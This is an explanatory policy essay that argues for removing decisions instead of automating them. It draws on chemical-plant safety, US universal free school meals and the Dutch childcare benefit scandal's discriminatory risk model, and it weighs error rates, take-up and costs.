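# Removing a High-Stakes Decision Instead of Automating It

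## What it means to remove a decision instead of automating it

Governments, courts and insurers make millions of decisions a year about individual people, such as who qualifies for a benefit, who waits for trial in jail, and whose treatment the insurer will pay for. Some of these decisions go wrong often, and a wrong one can leave a household unable to pay its rent. The usual proposal today is to improve the decisions with a statistical model that learns from past cases. Another option is to remove the decision, which means changing the policy or task so that nobody, human or machine, has to judge each person or request.

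Suppose a state pays child benefit only to families below an income limit and suspects that some families above the limit are claiming it. It can keep the limit and enforce it better by building a model that scores every claim and sending inspectors to the highest scores. Or it can remove the limit and pay every family with children, so that it no longer needs to check income. Neither choice is obviously right, because removing the limit ends the inspections and the mistakes that came with them but costs more, since families above the old limit now get the money too.

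### Errors, take-up and burden

A *classifier* is a rule or model that sorts cases into groups, such as eligible and ineligible. A clerk with an income table applies a classifier just as a neural network does. Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. In an *exclusion error*, a person does not receive something they should, and in an *inclusion error*, a person receives something they should not. Arguments about fraud concern inclusion errors. Exclusion errors are harder to see, partly because there is no file on someone who never applied.

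A *means test* is a check of income or assets that determines whether an agency pays someone and how much. A *universal benefit* goes to everyone in a broad group without a means test. *Take-up* is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. In the United States, it is roughly 30 to 80 percent for targeted programmes and almost 100 percent for Social Security, the public pension scheme, according to a Health Affairs policy brief (2020). The programmes also differ in other ways, including how much the government already knows from payroll records, so these figures do not show how much of the gap the means test causes.

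Part of the explanation is *administrative burden*, the demands that dealing with the state places on a person. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides it into learning costs (finding out that a programme exists and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and effort spent on forms and documents) and psychological costs, such as stress and stigma. Burden can produce an exclusion error even when the agency misjudges no one. An eligible person who gives up halfway through the form gets nothing, and statistics on the accuracy of the agency's decisions don't include her.

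Means tests do not always come with heavy burdens on applicants. *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023) points out that existing theories equate targeted programmes with heavier burdens, but that the past thirty years in the United States have been more complicated. An agency can keep a means test and do the paperwork itself. *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* (Herd and Moynihan, 2020) recommended this kind of shift from the individual to the government, with Social Security as one of the models. It would relieve applicants, but a person or a database would still determine who qualifies.

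### A check on a million people

If 1 percent of a million claimants are ineligible, that is 10,000 people. A check that gives the right answer 95 percent of the time for both eligible and ineligible people catches 9,500 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 990,000 eligible people, which is 49,500, so about five in every six people it flags are eligible. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of claimants who are ineligible, is so low that 5 percent of the eligible group is far more people than 95 percent of the ineligible group.

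| | Ineligible, flagged | Eligible, wrongly flagged | Ineligible, still paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that is right 95% of the time | 9,500 | 49,500 | 500 |
| Same check, false alarms cut to 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 500 |
| No check | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

A much better classifier, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, still flags 9,900 eligible people, more than the number of ineligible people it catches. Dropping the check means flagging nobody and paying all 10,000 ineligible people.

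Which row is best depends on what each error costs. Let *B* be the cost of paying one ineligible person and *H* the harm of wrongly flagging one eligible person. Leaving aside staff and software, the original check saves 9,500 × *B* and does 49,500 × *H* of damage, so it is worth running only if *H* is below about 0.19 × *B*. If a wrong payment costs £1,000, a false flag must do less than about £190 of harm. The better check raises that ceiling to about £960. More generally, with *p* the share of claimants who are ineligible, *s* the share of those whom the check catches, *f* the false-alarm rate and *c* the running cost per claimant, the check pays for itself when

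*p* × *s* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H* + *c*.

A flag that leads to a polite letter asking for a payslip might do £20 of harm, in which case even the crude check is well worth running. A flag that stops the rent money does far more harm, and *H* was enormous in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The base rate matters as much. If 10 percent of claimants were ineligible, the original check would catch 95,000 people and wrongly flag 45,000, and it would be worth running with *H* as high as £2,100. A better classifier can also be a good use of money. To compare spending on prediction with spending on access, researchers now use the prediction-access ratio, the gain from serving more people divided by the gain from predicting better.

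The arithmetic assumes that the figure of 10,000 would not change if the check were dropped, which is the weakest part of the case for dropping it. Griffiths, in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*, recounts that applicants for Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main working-age benefit, could at one time prove their identity online and get an advance loan without meeting any staff. Auditors suspected fraud in around 100,000 claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million. In September 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions began requiring a face-to-face interview, and fraud fell. It waived the interview during the pandemic, and fraud surged, though claims had also jumped to about seven times their usual number. In the worked example, if ending the check drew in another 40,000 ineligible claimants, the original check would break even at a harm of £1,000 per false flag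 instead of £190.

Dropping a check also differs from changing the rule behind it. Without the check, the 10,000 recipients above the income limit are still breaking a rule, though nobody enforces it. If the legislature abolishes the limit, they become eligible and are no longer inclusion errors. But everyone else above the limit also becomes eligible, including people who never thought of claiming, so the program may have to pay far more people than those 10,000.

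### Ways to remove a decision

The simplest way to remove a means test is to pay everyone. An agency that pays a universal child benefit must still determine which children exist, whether they live in the country and which parent should get the money. A *remaining decision* is a judgment that the agency must still make after the redesign, or one that the redesign moves to another office, programme or time.

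When paying everyone costs too much, a government can decide who gets paid by area or group, such as a school, district, or age band. It then judges a few thousand places once every few years instead of millions of people every year. It also accepts that it will pay some well-off people who live in poor districts and miss some poor people who live in well-off ones.

Another way is to change the default. Under *automatic enrolment*, an agency uses existing records to sign up eligible people unless they opt out. The eligibility rule stays the same, but people no longer have to hear of the programme, apply and prove that they qualify. People missing from the records are still left out, and they may well be the ones in most trouble.

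Legislators can also rewrite the legal test so that officials can apply it using existing records. Deciding whether a person is capable of work requires judgment, and two doctors may disagree, but a date of birth is enough to establish whether she has turned 66. The age test is coarser, since many people cannot work at 60 and others happily work at 70.

Finally, lawmakers or managers can remove a decision by taking away the power to act on it. If an insurer may not refuse a treatment that a doctor has ordered, nobody at the insurer has to judge whether the patient needs it. The doctor still makes that judgment, but the insurer no longer checks it, so any overtreatment the insurer used to stop goes ahead.

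### What removal is not

Handing the decision back to a person does not remove it. A clerk who is right 95 percent of the time wrongly flags 49,500 people, as many as the software does, but more slowly. Putting a person in charge of the software does not reliably help either. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites critics of human-oversight rules who argue that oversight can become a rubber stamp for harmful systems, and that front-line staff then take the blame for failures they have little control over.

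Moving a decision elsewhere is easier to mistake for progress, because the figures improve where it used to be made. With Universal Credit, for example, the department's own research showed that only a third of applicants could prove their identity through the government's online service, and the rest had to take documents to a Jobcentre. Some waited well beyond the standard five weeks for their first payment. Griffiths notes that these delays never appeared in the official statistics on prompt payment, because a claim only becomes live after the identity check.

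Removing a decision is hardest to distinguish from simplifying a policy only so that software can run it. Universal Credit replaced six means-tested benefits with a single monthly payment. For most employees, software calculates the payment from wage data that employers send to the tax authority. Claimants no longer hand in wage slips when their earnings change, and no clerk assesses their earnings. But the means test remains, and it now runs every month, whereas the tax credits that Universal Credit replaced generally fixed payments for a year.

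Assessment periods run monthly from the day a claimant first qualifies, and their dates never change. The system counts the wages it records in each period. Someone whose employer pays every four weeks, or pays early because of a bank holiday, can therefore have two pay packets in one period. Her award then shrinks or falls to zero, even though she has earned no more than usual. The next payment is generally higher, but many claimants permanently lose a work allowance, the part of their earnings that the calculation ignores.

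Griffiths draws on interviews with 90 claimants in 53 households, 63 of whom the researchers interviewed again in 2020. Claimants could not predict their income, and staff often could not explain the amounts. Some working mothers cut their hours or gave up their jobs because managing the claim was so demanding. A sample of that size, from four areas that were among the first to get the full system, can show how these problems arise but not how common they are. In 2020 four lone parents won a court case against the department, which had argued that a redesign would cost more than £7 million. The judges found the treatment of their wages irrational because it defeated the benefit's aim of making work pay. The department then changed the rules for people on monthly salaries, but not for those paid weekly or every four weeks. Ministers and officials continued to describe the monthly assessment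 as something they could not change.

When 3.7 million people applied after the first lockdown, automation helped the department pay more than nine in ten eligible claims in full and on time, though this also took some 10,000 of its own staff and thousands of borrowed civil servants. But automation did not make the payments accurate. In 2019/20, overpayments came to 9.4 percent of Universal Credit awards, the highest rate of any benefit. An age test depends directly on a date of birth, but the date wages arrive is only a proxy for what a household has to live on, and a poor one when paydays don't line up with the calendar.

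### Where the idea comes from

Safety engineers worked out much of this reasoning for chemical plants. In 1974, at Flixborough in England, temporary piping between two reactors failed and released 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour, which exploded and killed 28 people. Until then, according to NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, engineers had controlled hazards with better procedures, more interlocks and better emergency response. Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, proposed removing the hazard instead. In a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he asked whether plants needed such large quantities of dangerous material at all, according to CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

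Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* gives an example that involves judgment more than chemistry, in which two workers had to coordinate to operate valves on different floors. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding without training or a better intercom. The book also compares kinds of fire protection. Someone or something has to turn on a water spray, and its valves may stick. Insulation doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off. A material that does not burn needs neither spray nor insulation. A fraud model is like the spray because it protects only when it works.

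The machine-safety standard ISO 12100 turns this preference into a fixed order. Designers first avoid a hazard or limit it by design, then add protective devices, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain the appeal and the drawback of this order. A robot arm that always moves slowly is safe without any sensor, but it is also slow when nobody is near. A robot that slows down only near people gets more done, but its safety depends on the detector. The strictest class of safety function may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while learned classifiers on common tasks in 2022 generally got between one in ten and one in a thousand cases wrong.

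Kletz did not think hazards could always be removed, and he called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Petrol is useful because it burns, so no refinery can eliminate the fire risk by design, and a change that reduces one hazard may introduce another. Similarly, a benefits programme meant to reach the poorest people with a small budget relies on selecting who receives the money, so removing that decision may defeat its purpose.

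Business consultants reached a similar idea separately. Michael Hammer, who taught computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that companies were using computers "simply to automate outdated processes", in the words of the Los Angeles Times (1993). He popularised the argument in a 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article, and "Don't Automate, Obliterate" became the call of the movement that followed, according to Knowledge Jump's *Business Process Re-engineering (BPR)*. Its proponents' favourite example was Ford, which had 500 accounts payable clerks where Mazda had a handful. According to strategy+business, the only difference was Ford's invoice process. Ford cut the process, and the saving came from eliminating three-fourths of its accounts payable jobs. Faster software for matching invoices would not have addressed why Ford needed the invoices.

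### What AI risk guidance asks

Guidance on AI risk covers alternatives to automating a decision but doesn't quite address removing the decision itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. According to its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the early work of mapping a system's context should inform a first decision on "the need for an AI solution" and on whether to go ahead at all. *Map*, a chapter of the companion playbook, recommends considering "non-AI or non-technology alternatives", and its examples are semi-autonomous or mostly manual ways of collecting and evaluating information. The corresponding line in *Manage* covers "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods", and the suggestions under it are again about less automated procedures for the same functions.

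An agency could follow all of this, replace its fraud model with clerks and a spreadsheet, and never ask whether the income limit was worth enforcing. The word "approaches" is broad enough to cover a change of rule, but NIST does not spell that out. Dobbe goes further, drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that designers should define the states a whole system must never enter and design the system to prevent them, instead of perfecting the model inside it. NIST is now revising its framework, after a White House plan of July 2025 instructed it to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which concerns alternatives. Better wording would also not change the fact that the people who carry out a risk assessment usually work for the team that wants the system, and that in public benefits the power to change the rule belongs to a legislature.

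## Free school meals for everyone instead of an income check

In 2010 the US Congress used that power on school meals. The federal government subsidises lunch for about 30 million children a day, and most schools had long charged each child according to family income. The Healthy, Hunger-Free Kids Act lets schools in poor areas join the Community Eligibility Provision ("the provision"), under which they serve free breakfast and lunch to every student and collect no income forms. In the 2025–26 school year 55,362 schools with 27.6 million children took part, according to the Food Research and Action Center (FRAC), which campaigns against hunger.

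### How a school decides who eats free

A school that keeps the check sorts children into three groups. Children from households with incomes up to 130 percent of the federal poverty line eat free. Those between 130 and 185 percent pay a reduced price, at most 40 cents for lunch, and the rest pay whatever the district charges. For a family of four in 2026, the two limits are $42,900 and $61,050 (NPR, *As millions of kids lose SNAP food benefits*, 2026). The government pays the school for each meal at a rate set by the child's group. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Free School Meal Policies* (Cai, 2026) gives the 2025–26 lunch rates as $4.77 for a free lunch, $4.37 for a reduced-price one and $0.52 for a full-price one. An income mistake that puts a child in the wrong group therefore changes both what the child pays and what the school receives.

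Parents apply each year on a form that asks for household size and income, and districts must verify a sample of the forms. Billings and Carter (2020) explain in *Serving Free School Meals through the Community Eligibility Provision (CEP)*, a briefing for Congress, that some children need no income test. These include children whose households already receive food aid from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), and children who are homeless or in foster care. Under *direct certification*, their parents don't have to fill in the form. State agencies compare the SNAP rolls with school enrolment lists and send each district the matching names, and the district certifies those children for free meals. States must do this with SNAP records, and 44 of them now also use records from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

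### What replaces the application

Under the provision, a district assesses schools instead of children. It counts its *identified students*, meaning those it can certify without a form, and divides by enrolment. It can do this for one school, a group of schools or the whole district, so grouping a better-off school with a poor one can help it qualify. If the result is at least 25 percent, the district may opt in. The threshold was 40 percent until the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) lowered it in October 2023. The district uses its figures for 1 April to decide about the following school year (Peetz Stephens, 2026, *Some Schools Stop Free Meals for All as SNAP Enrollment Falls*). The schools then feed everyone free for four years, after which the district repeats the count and decides whether to opt in again.

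The same percentage determines the funding. The district multiplies it by 1.6, and the government pays the free rate for that share of the meals and the full-price rate for the rest. The multiplier accounts for children who do not appear in the matched records but whose families would qualify if they filled in a form. At 62.5 percent, the government pays the free rate for every meal, so a higher percentage brings in no more money.

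| Identified students | Lunches paid at the free rate | Average federal payment per lunch, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | $2.22 |
| 40% | 64% | $3.24 |
| 50% | 80% | $3.92 |
| 62.5% or more | 100% | $4.77 |

One national multiplier replaces millions of income assessments, but it cannot be right for every school. A school where many poor families don't sign up for SNAP gets too little, and one where nearly all of them do may get too much. Congress has considered making the terms both stricter and more generous. A 2016 House bill would have raised the eligibility threshold to 60 percent, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to make 6,500 schools ineligible and save about $1.6 billion over ten years. Bills in 2019 would have raised the multiplier to 1.8.

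The table may also explain why the lower threshold changed so little. A school with 25 percent identified students would receive $2.22 a lunch on average and could no longer charge anyone. In states that do not top up the federal money, only about 7 percent of newly eligible schools joined in 2024–25, the first full year, according to a study by FRAC (2026) with the Urban Institute.

### What the error study counted

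USDA periodically commissions a study of mistakes in school meals. *Third Access, Participation, Eligibility, and Certification Study (APEC-III) Final Report* (Milfort, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) covers a national sample of schools in 2017–18. Where schools had kept the income check, interviewers visited families, asked about income in more detail than the form does, and saw pay stubs or similar documents from 89 percent of those who took part. The researchers worked out which group each child belonged in and compared it with the district's list. They counted a directly certified child as correct if the district could produce the matching record. Of the children whose families had applied or whom the district had certified directly, 20.04 percent were in the wrong group.

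Most mistakes favoured the family, with 14.46 percent of children getting too much help and 5.58 percent too little. About half of the mistakes confused free meals with reduced-price ones. The error rate is 9.89 percent if it counts only mistakes about whether a child qualified for any help. Mistakes were most common in the reduced-price group, where more than half of the children belonged in another group, partly because family income has to fall within a narrow band. A third of the applicants whom districts turned down should have received some help. Only 31 percent of sampled households answered the survey, so the results may be biased even after weighting. Schools told many parents who asked about the survey that it was probably a fraud.

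Schools under the provision do not put children in groups, so the researchers instead checked the records of identified students behind the claims of 130 schools and recalculated the share of meals each school could claim at the free rate. On average, the schools had claimed 95.76 percent and the records supported 93.11 percent, an error rate of 2.65 percentage points. USDA's summary of the findings, *Third Access, Participation, Eligibility, And Certification Study (APEC-III), SY 2017-18*, compares 20.0 percent with 2.7 percent, although the first is a share of children and the second is a difference between two shares of meals.

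The definition of error for provision schools also counts only overclaims. A school must have claimed more than its records justify, and its corrected percentage of identified students must fall below 62.5. A district that overlooked half its SNAP children and claimed too little made no error under this definition. The previous study, for 2012–13, did count such oversights, and its figure was minus 2.19 points, meaning that schools claimed less than they could have. Only a few states had the provision then, and Milfort and colleagues warn against reading the two figures as a trend. They also caution that the 2.65 figure is less reliable than their other estimates because it rests on small samples of records.

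For schools with the check, the 20 percent figure leaves out children whose parents never applied. In calculating wrong payments, the researchers treated these children as correctly paying full price. Neither figure therefore includes the exclusion errors that the form causes.

Schools with the check received $627 million too much for lunches, or 6.6 percent of their lunch funding. Subtracting their wrong payments from the national total leaves about $98 million in wrong payments to schools under the provision, or roughly 2.4 percent of what they received. The provision's schools still do better in this closer comparison, but by a factor of nearly three instead of more than seven.

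Some of the remaining gap comes from the rule change, since a child above the income limit who eats free no longer counts as an inclusion error. In the Texas schools that adopted free meals for all, Cai found that 80 percent of students had qualified for free or reduced-price meals. Under the old rule, free meals for the other fifth would all count as errors.

Direct certification, which matches children to other records, shows roughly how much better classification can help while the income check stays in place. Among children certified for free meals, 8.66 percent of those matched from other records were in the wrong group, against 25.86 percent of those certified from a form. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of matching, because a documented match counted as correct whatever interviewers learned about income. As matching spread, the share of children affected by parents'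 reporting mistakes fell from 23 percent in 2005–06 to 12 percent in 2017–18. The overall error rate fell only from 22.5 to 20.0 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Poor families missing from the records still need to fill out the form.

### Meals, test scores and earnings

Dropping the income check gets more children to eat at school. *Universal Free School Meals and School and Student Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, began with 2,784 records and kept six studies, which covered more than 11,000 schools. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for higher lunch participation and low or very low for everything else. Attendance stayed the same or improved slightly in two studies. The findings of less obesity and fewer suspensions each come from one study.

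*Universal Free School Meal Policies and Participation* (Ramponi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared states with different policies, using schools' monthly meal claims from the autumns of 2019 to 2023. It used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in schools whose rules stayed the same from the change in schools whose rules changed. Schools that joined the provision after the pandemic gained 23 percentage points in lunch participation and 13 in breakfast. Ending the temporary nationwide free meals of the pandemic in 2022 cut lunch participation by 12 points.

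The same study covers four states that made smaller changes. Arizona and Louisiana dropped the reduced-price charge, Texas dropped it for breakfast, and New Jersey raised the income limit for free meals to 200 percent of the poverty line. All four kept the income check, and the study found no significant rise in participation. These changes reached far fewer children, though, and the data cover only one autumn under the new rules.

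Cai's estimate for Texas is much lower than 23 points. Participation rose by 6.2 points, or about 20 extra meals per student a year. Cai studied about 1,800 schools that began free meals for all between 2012 and 2018, some under an older federal option, and compared early adopters with schools that had not yet switched. Poverty may explain part of the difference, since about three-quarters of students in the Texas adopters already ate school lunch, which left less room for an increase. Other studies that Cai reviews found gains of 5 to 18 points, with larger gains in less poor schools. Texas children who already qualified for free or reduced-price meals also ate more school meals, which Cai takes as a sign of less stigma and paperwork.

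The extra meals did not raise test scores. For grades 3 to 8, Cai's estimate is 0.001 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.008. Absences and suspensions did not change either, but school readiness scores in pre-kindergarten rose by 2 to 4 percent. Several earlier studies had found test score gains of 0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations for some groups of students. Cai argues that those results depend on the details of the statistical model, and that the positive estimates are at least ten times the effects of common income transfers and education policies. A randomised trial of free breakfast for all, which had a stronger design than the earlier studies, also found no effect on scores, and the children mostly replaced breakfast at home with breakfast at school.

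To study later outcomes, Cai linked the school records of people born between 1986 and 2006 to data on college and wages. Within each district, Cai compared students young enough to have had free meals for all with those who had already left school, using districts that adopted later as a control. SAT scores, dropout rates, graduation and college entry did not change. Among those who had the free meals in middle or high school, Cai can rule out a gain in earnings at age 21 of more than about 4 to 6 percent. Age 21 is early to judge a career, and the Texas wage records miss anyone who works in another state.

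Free school lunches in Sweden in the 1950s and 1960s raised lifetime earnings by 3 percent, according to research that Cai cites. But Swedish children had no publicly funded lunch before that, while Texas was already feeding most of its poor children. Removing the income check there added a modest number of meals, many of them for children who were not short of food.

### Paying for children who could pay

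The government pays $0.52 towards lunch for a child from a well-off family in a school with the income check, and $4.77 in a school that receives full funding under the provision. The extra $4.25 comes to $765 over 180 school days for a child who eats lunch every day. Much of this replaces money that parents were already spending. Families above the income limits save roughly $3.00 a lunch and $1.40 a breakfast. In studies that Cai reviews, families with children save about $214 a year and the federal subsidy rises by roughly $72 per student.

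Cai evaluates the provision by its *marginal value of public funds*, which is what recipients would be willing to pay for a policy divided by its net cost to the government. The result is about 0.4, meaning families value each public dollar spent on the provision at about 40 cents. The estimate ranges from 0.2 to 1.1 depending on how much families value the meals, and Cai cautions against treating it as a pass-or-fail test. The measure weights a dollar saved by a poor family the same as one saved by a rich family. The provision also nearly eliminates unpaid meal debt and the practice of giving children who owe money a different meal or none. The embarrassment that practice causes children is hard to value in dollars.

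The case for removing the check depends a good deal on how poor the school is. Where 80 percent of children qualify for help, the government pays for the other 20 percent, and nobody has to assess the children who qualify. At a school at the 25 percent threshold, the multiplier implies that about 40 percent of meals would go to children eligible for free meals, so most of the additional spending would go to families who could pay.

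FRAC's study with the Urban Institute found that districts generally gained more in federal payments than they lost in lunch money. Districts with few identified students can lose money, and Rappahannock County in Virginia decided in June 2026 to leave the program because the payments did not cover its costs.

### When the SNAP rolls shrink

Nobody at a school under the provision judges a family's income, but SNAP and Medicaid officials still do, and the school's funding depends on their decisions. Suppose a school has 1,000 students who all eat lunch, and fewer than 62.5 percent of them are identified. If ten children lose SNAP, the school loses the free rate on 16 lunches, or about $68, each day, even if the children's families earn no more than before.

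Miami-Dade County in Florida, the nation's third-largest school district, fed all its students free for four years. At the start, 64 percent of them were directly certified, just enough for full funding. By 2026 the figure was 45.1 percent, according to WLRN's *No more universal free meals in Miami-Dade schools* (2026). Cabrera's *Vuelve el cobro de alimentos en 219 escuelas* reports that from August, 121 schools continued to feed everyone free and 219 went back to charging. Lunch in those 219 schools now costs $4.20, up from $2.25 or $2.50 in 2019–20. Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *M-DCPS Will Offer Free Breakfast and Lunch at Qualifying Schools* (2026) describes a plan under which all students would eat free for the first 30 days of the school year or until the district had settled their eligibility.

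At 45.1 percent, the district was still far above the 25 percent threshold for offering free meals everywhere, although it said it no longer qualified. It had lost full funding. By the formula, it would now receive the free rate for 72 percent of lunches, or an average of $3.59 per lunch instead of $4.77. Cabrera reports that 96.8 percent of the meal programme's revenue is federal, so the district had little other money to fill the gap.

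It is unclear how much of the fall came from SNAP. The 2025 federal budget law tightened SNAP's work rules and excluded many immigrants, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, estimates that more than a million children have lost food aid since July 2025. The district blamed changing demographics and fewer newly arrived students, and its enrolment fell 4 percent in a year, according to K-12 Dive. School nutrition experts told NPR that they could not say how much SNAP had driven the changes in Miami-Dade and elsewhere. Some schools in Houston, the San Antonio area and Palm Beach County also ended free meals for all. More may follow, because under the four-year cycle a school that joined in 2024 need not count again until 2028.

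A child whose family loses SNAP can therefore lose her free lunch because her own automatic certification ends, or because her school no longer has enough automatically certified children to offer free meals to everyone. She may still qualify on her family's income, but her parents now have to fill in the form. Some immigrant parents have a new reason not to, because a rule that the Department of Homeland Security finalised in July 2026 lets officials refuse permanent residence to applicants who rely on public benefits, including free or reduced-price school meals.

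Nine states avoid much of this risk by using their own money to pay for free meals in every school. Those states still lose federal funding when SNAP enrollment falls, but parents do not automatically have to fill out the forms again.

### The income data that went with the forms

Officials also used the meal forms to see which schools had many poor children, and some funding programmes relied on that information. Schools that stopped collecting the forms needed another way to show how poor their students were. For schools under the provision, the Georgia Department of Education lists separate guidance on Title I (federal money for schools with many poor children), E-rate (a discount on internet services) and exam fee reductions.

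Cai notes that Texas still collects information on family income to hold schools to account, but outside the department that runs school meals, so a mistake in judging income no longer deprives a child of lunch. The alternative is to measure poverty by the percentage of identified students, which requires no form. But then a school's students appear less poor whenever SNAP tightens its rules, and the school could lose money meant for poor students just as their families lose food aid. Neither substitute has to be very accurate to match the school meal forms, which put many children in the wrong group.

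Researchers also lose information, because cashiers in these schools count the meals but no longer record which children are from poor families. To compare participation by income once meals were free for all, Cai had to use a subset of Texas schools under Provision 2, the older option, because those schools collect income forms in their first year.

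## Replacing the Dutch childcare benefit after its scandal

The Dutch government pays childcare benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn, and later works out what it owed them. A mistake about a family's income can therefore leave parents in debt, whereas in an American school it changes the price of a lunch. For more than a decade, officials demanded back whole years of benefit from parents who had made small paperwork errors or none at all. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Its successors plan to abolish the benefit on 1 January 2029 and stop assessing parents' incomes altogether.

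### How an advance becomes a debt

Dutch parents buy childcare from providers and claim part of the price back. The amount depends on the hours of care, the hourly price up to a legal maximum, and a percentage that falls as household income rises:

benefit = percentage for that income × hours × hourly price.

In January nobody knows the year's income or childcare hours, so parents estimate both and receive a monthly advance. After the year ends, the agency compares the estimates with the tax return and the hours actually used, and reclaims any overpayment.

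Suppose a couple expects to use 1,800 hours of childcare at €10 an hour, with an income that entitles them to an 80 percent subsidy. They receive €14,400. One of them then gets a pay rise that lowers the subsidy to 74 percent, and the child needs only 1,600 hours. The final award is €11,840, so the couple owes €2,560 that it has already paid to the nursery. Careful parents would report such changes during the year, but some changes, such as a Christmas bonus, come too late for reporting to help. Until 2023, the law also capped the subsidised hours based on the working hours of the parent who worked less.

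Spending on the benefit rose from €1.6 billion in 2015 to €5.4 billion in 2025, according to *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Moinat* (Aartsen, 2026), the responsible minister's answer to a member of parliament. Nieuws.nl's *Ouders betaalden relatief minder voor kinderopvang 2025* (2026) gives official figures of 719,000 recipients in 2025 and an average reimbursement of 68 percent of day-care costs.

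The cabinet now blames the benefit's design. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Werk en Participatie* (2026), a letter of 21 April to the lower house of parliament, ministers write that parents get a high and uncertain advance to pay a bill that is certain, and that this uncertainty made the scandal possible. Better income forecasts would make the reclaims smaller, but no model can predict with certainty in January who will change jobs in October.

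### What the risk model did

In 2013 the tax authority's benefits office began using a risk model to choose which claims its staff should check by hand. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm, trained on past claims labelled correct or incorrect, that scored each new claim from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring claims went to an official, who was not told why the model had picked them. The office could stop the payments while it investigated. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and if the model had chosen their claim, the official might not have known.

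One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it scored higher. The newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2021 that a low income also raised the score. The labels make this worse because they mark claims only as "correct" or "incorrect". A claim can be incorrect because a parent lied or because she misread a form in her second language, so a model trained on these labels will pick out people who struggle with forms along with people who cheat.

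The Dutch data protection authority reported on the benefits office in July 2020. The office needed to know whether applicants were Dutch or lawfully resident, since the benefit depends on it. But it had also kept the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens years after it should have deleted the data, and had used nationality in its risk model and in its search for organised fraud. The authority found all three practices unlawful and both uses of nationality discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

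The risk model was only one way parents came under suspicion. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies, which match parents with childminders. When it suspected an agency, the office could stop the benefit of every parent who used that agency and ask each of them to prove their claim. The parliamentary inquiry found that officials assumed about 80 percent of the parents in such a group were cheating. That figure did not come from an algorithm, and a more accurate risk model would not have corrected it.

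### All or nothing

Parents must pay part of the bill themselves, and the office asked those under investigation to prove that they had paid their full share. If a parent could not, because a receipt was missing or she had paid slightly too little, the office treated her as having no right to any benefit for the year.

Suppose a parent has a childcare bill of €18,000 and receives a benefit of €14,400, which leaves her €3,600 to pay. She can document all but €300. Under a proportionate rule, officials would count €17,700 of costs, award 80 percent of that and reclaim €240. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they reclaimed the full €14,400, sixty times as much. Officials also classified some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan, so the whole sum was due at once. Some parents lost their homes or jobs.

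This rule limited what a better classifier could have achieved. Leaving out nationality would have ended one form of discrimination, and fewer false alarms would have spared parents whose claims were in order. But even with a perfect model, one that flagged every incorrect claim and no correct one, the parent in this example would still have received a bill for €14,400, because the recovery rule applied to everyone the agency accused, rightly or wrongly.

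Judges could have stopped this but for years did not. The administrative division of the Raad van State (Council of State), the country's highest general administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could reclaim a proportionate amount. The inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, because parliament had passed a rigid law without a general hardship clause and the courts had applied it.

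The familiar figure of 26,000 families was an early estimate. By 2025 almost 70,000 parents had asked the government to recognise them as victims, and it had recognised more than 40,000. That total mixes parents whom the model selected, parents affected by the group investigations, and parents whom the office treated too harshly after a routine check, so nobody can calculate the model's false-alarm rate from it. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000 each.

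### Five choices

The government had considered paying providers instead of parents. In 2017 the Raad van State, which also advises on bills, concluded that this would not be enough and that real simplification would require loosening the benefit's links to income and work. The government dropped the bill (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid en van Financiën*, 2025). A new plan followed in 2022, with a start date of January 2025, according to *National reforms in early childhood education and care* (2024) from Eurydice, the European Commission's education information network. The start has since been delayed by four years.

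The April 2026 letter presents the current plan as five choices.

| Choice | Judgment about parents that it removes |
|---|---|
| The same rate at every income | What the family will earn this year and, later, what it did earn |
| A high government share of the cost | None directly, but poor families need no separate top-up with its own income test |
| Payment straight to the provider | Whether the parent spent the money on childcare |
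| Providers report changes | Whether a parent failed to report a change, and whether she meant to |
| Checks before payment, with effect only for the future | Whether a parent was entitled to money she has already spent |

The flat rate depends on reimbursing a high share of the price. Parents on the lowest incomes already get 96 percent back. If the government kept its budget unchanged and gave everyone today's average of 68 percent, those parents would pay 32 percent of the price instead of 4. Protecting them would require a low-income supplement, so the agency would have to estimate incomes again.

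Some income checks may return through municipalities. The bill gives them more room to cover the parents' share of the cost, and the cabinet has set money aside for this to protect people on lower incomes. A municipality that helps only poor families will have to find out which families are poor. The amounts are much smaller than before, though, because the parents' share is only a few percent of the price.

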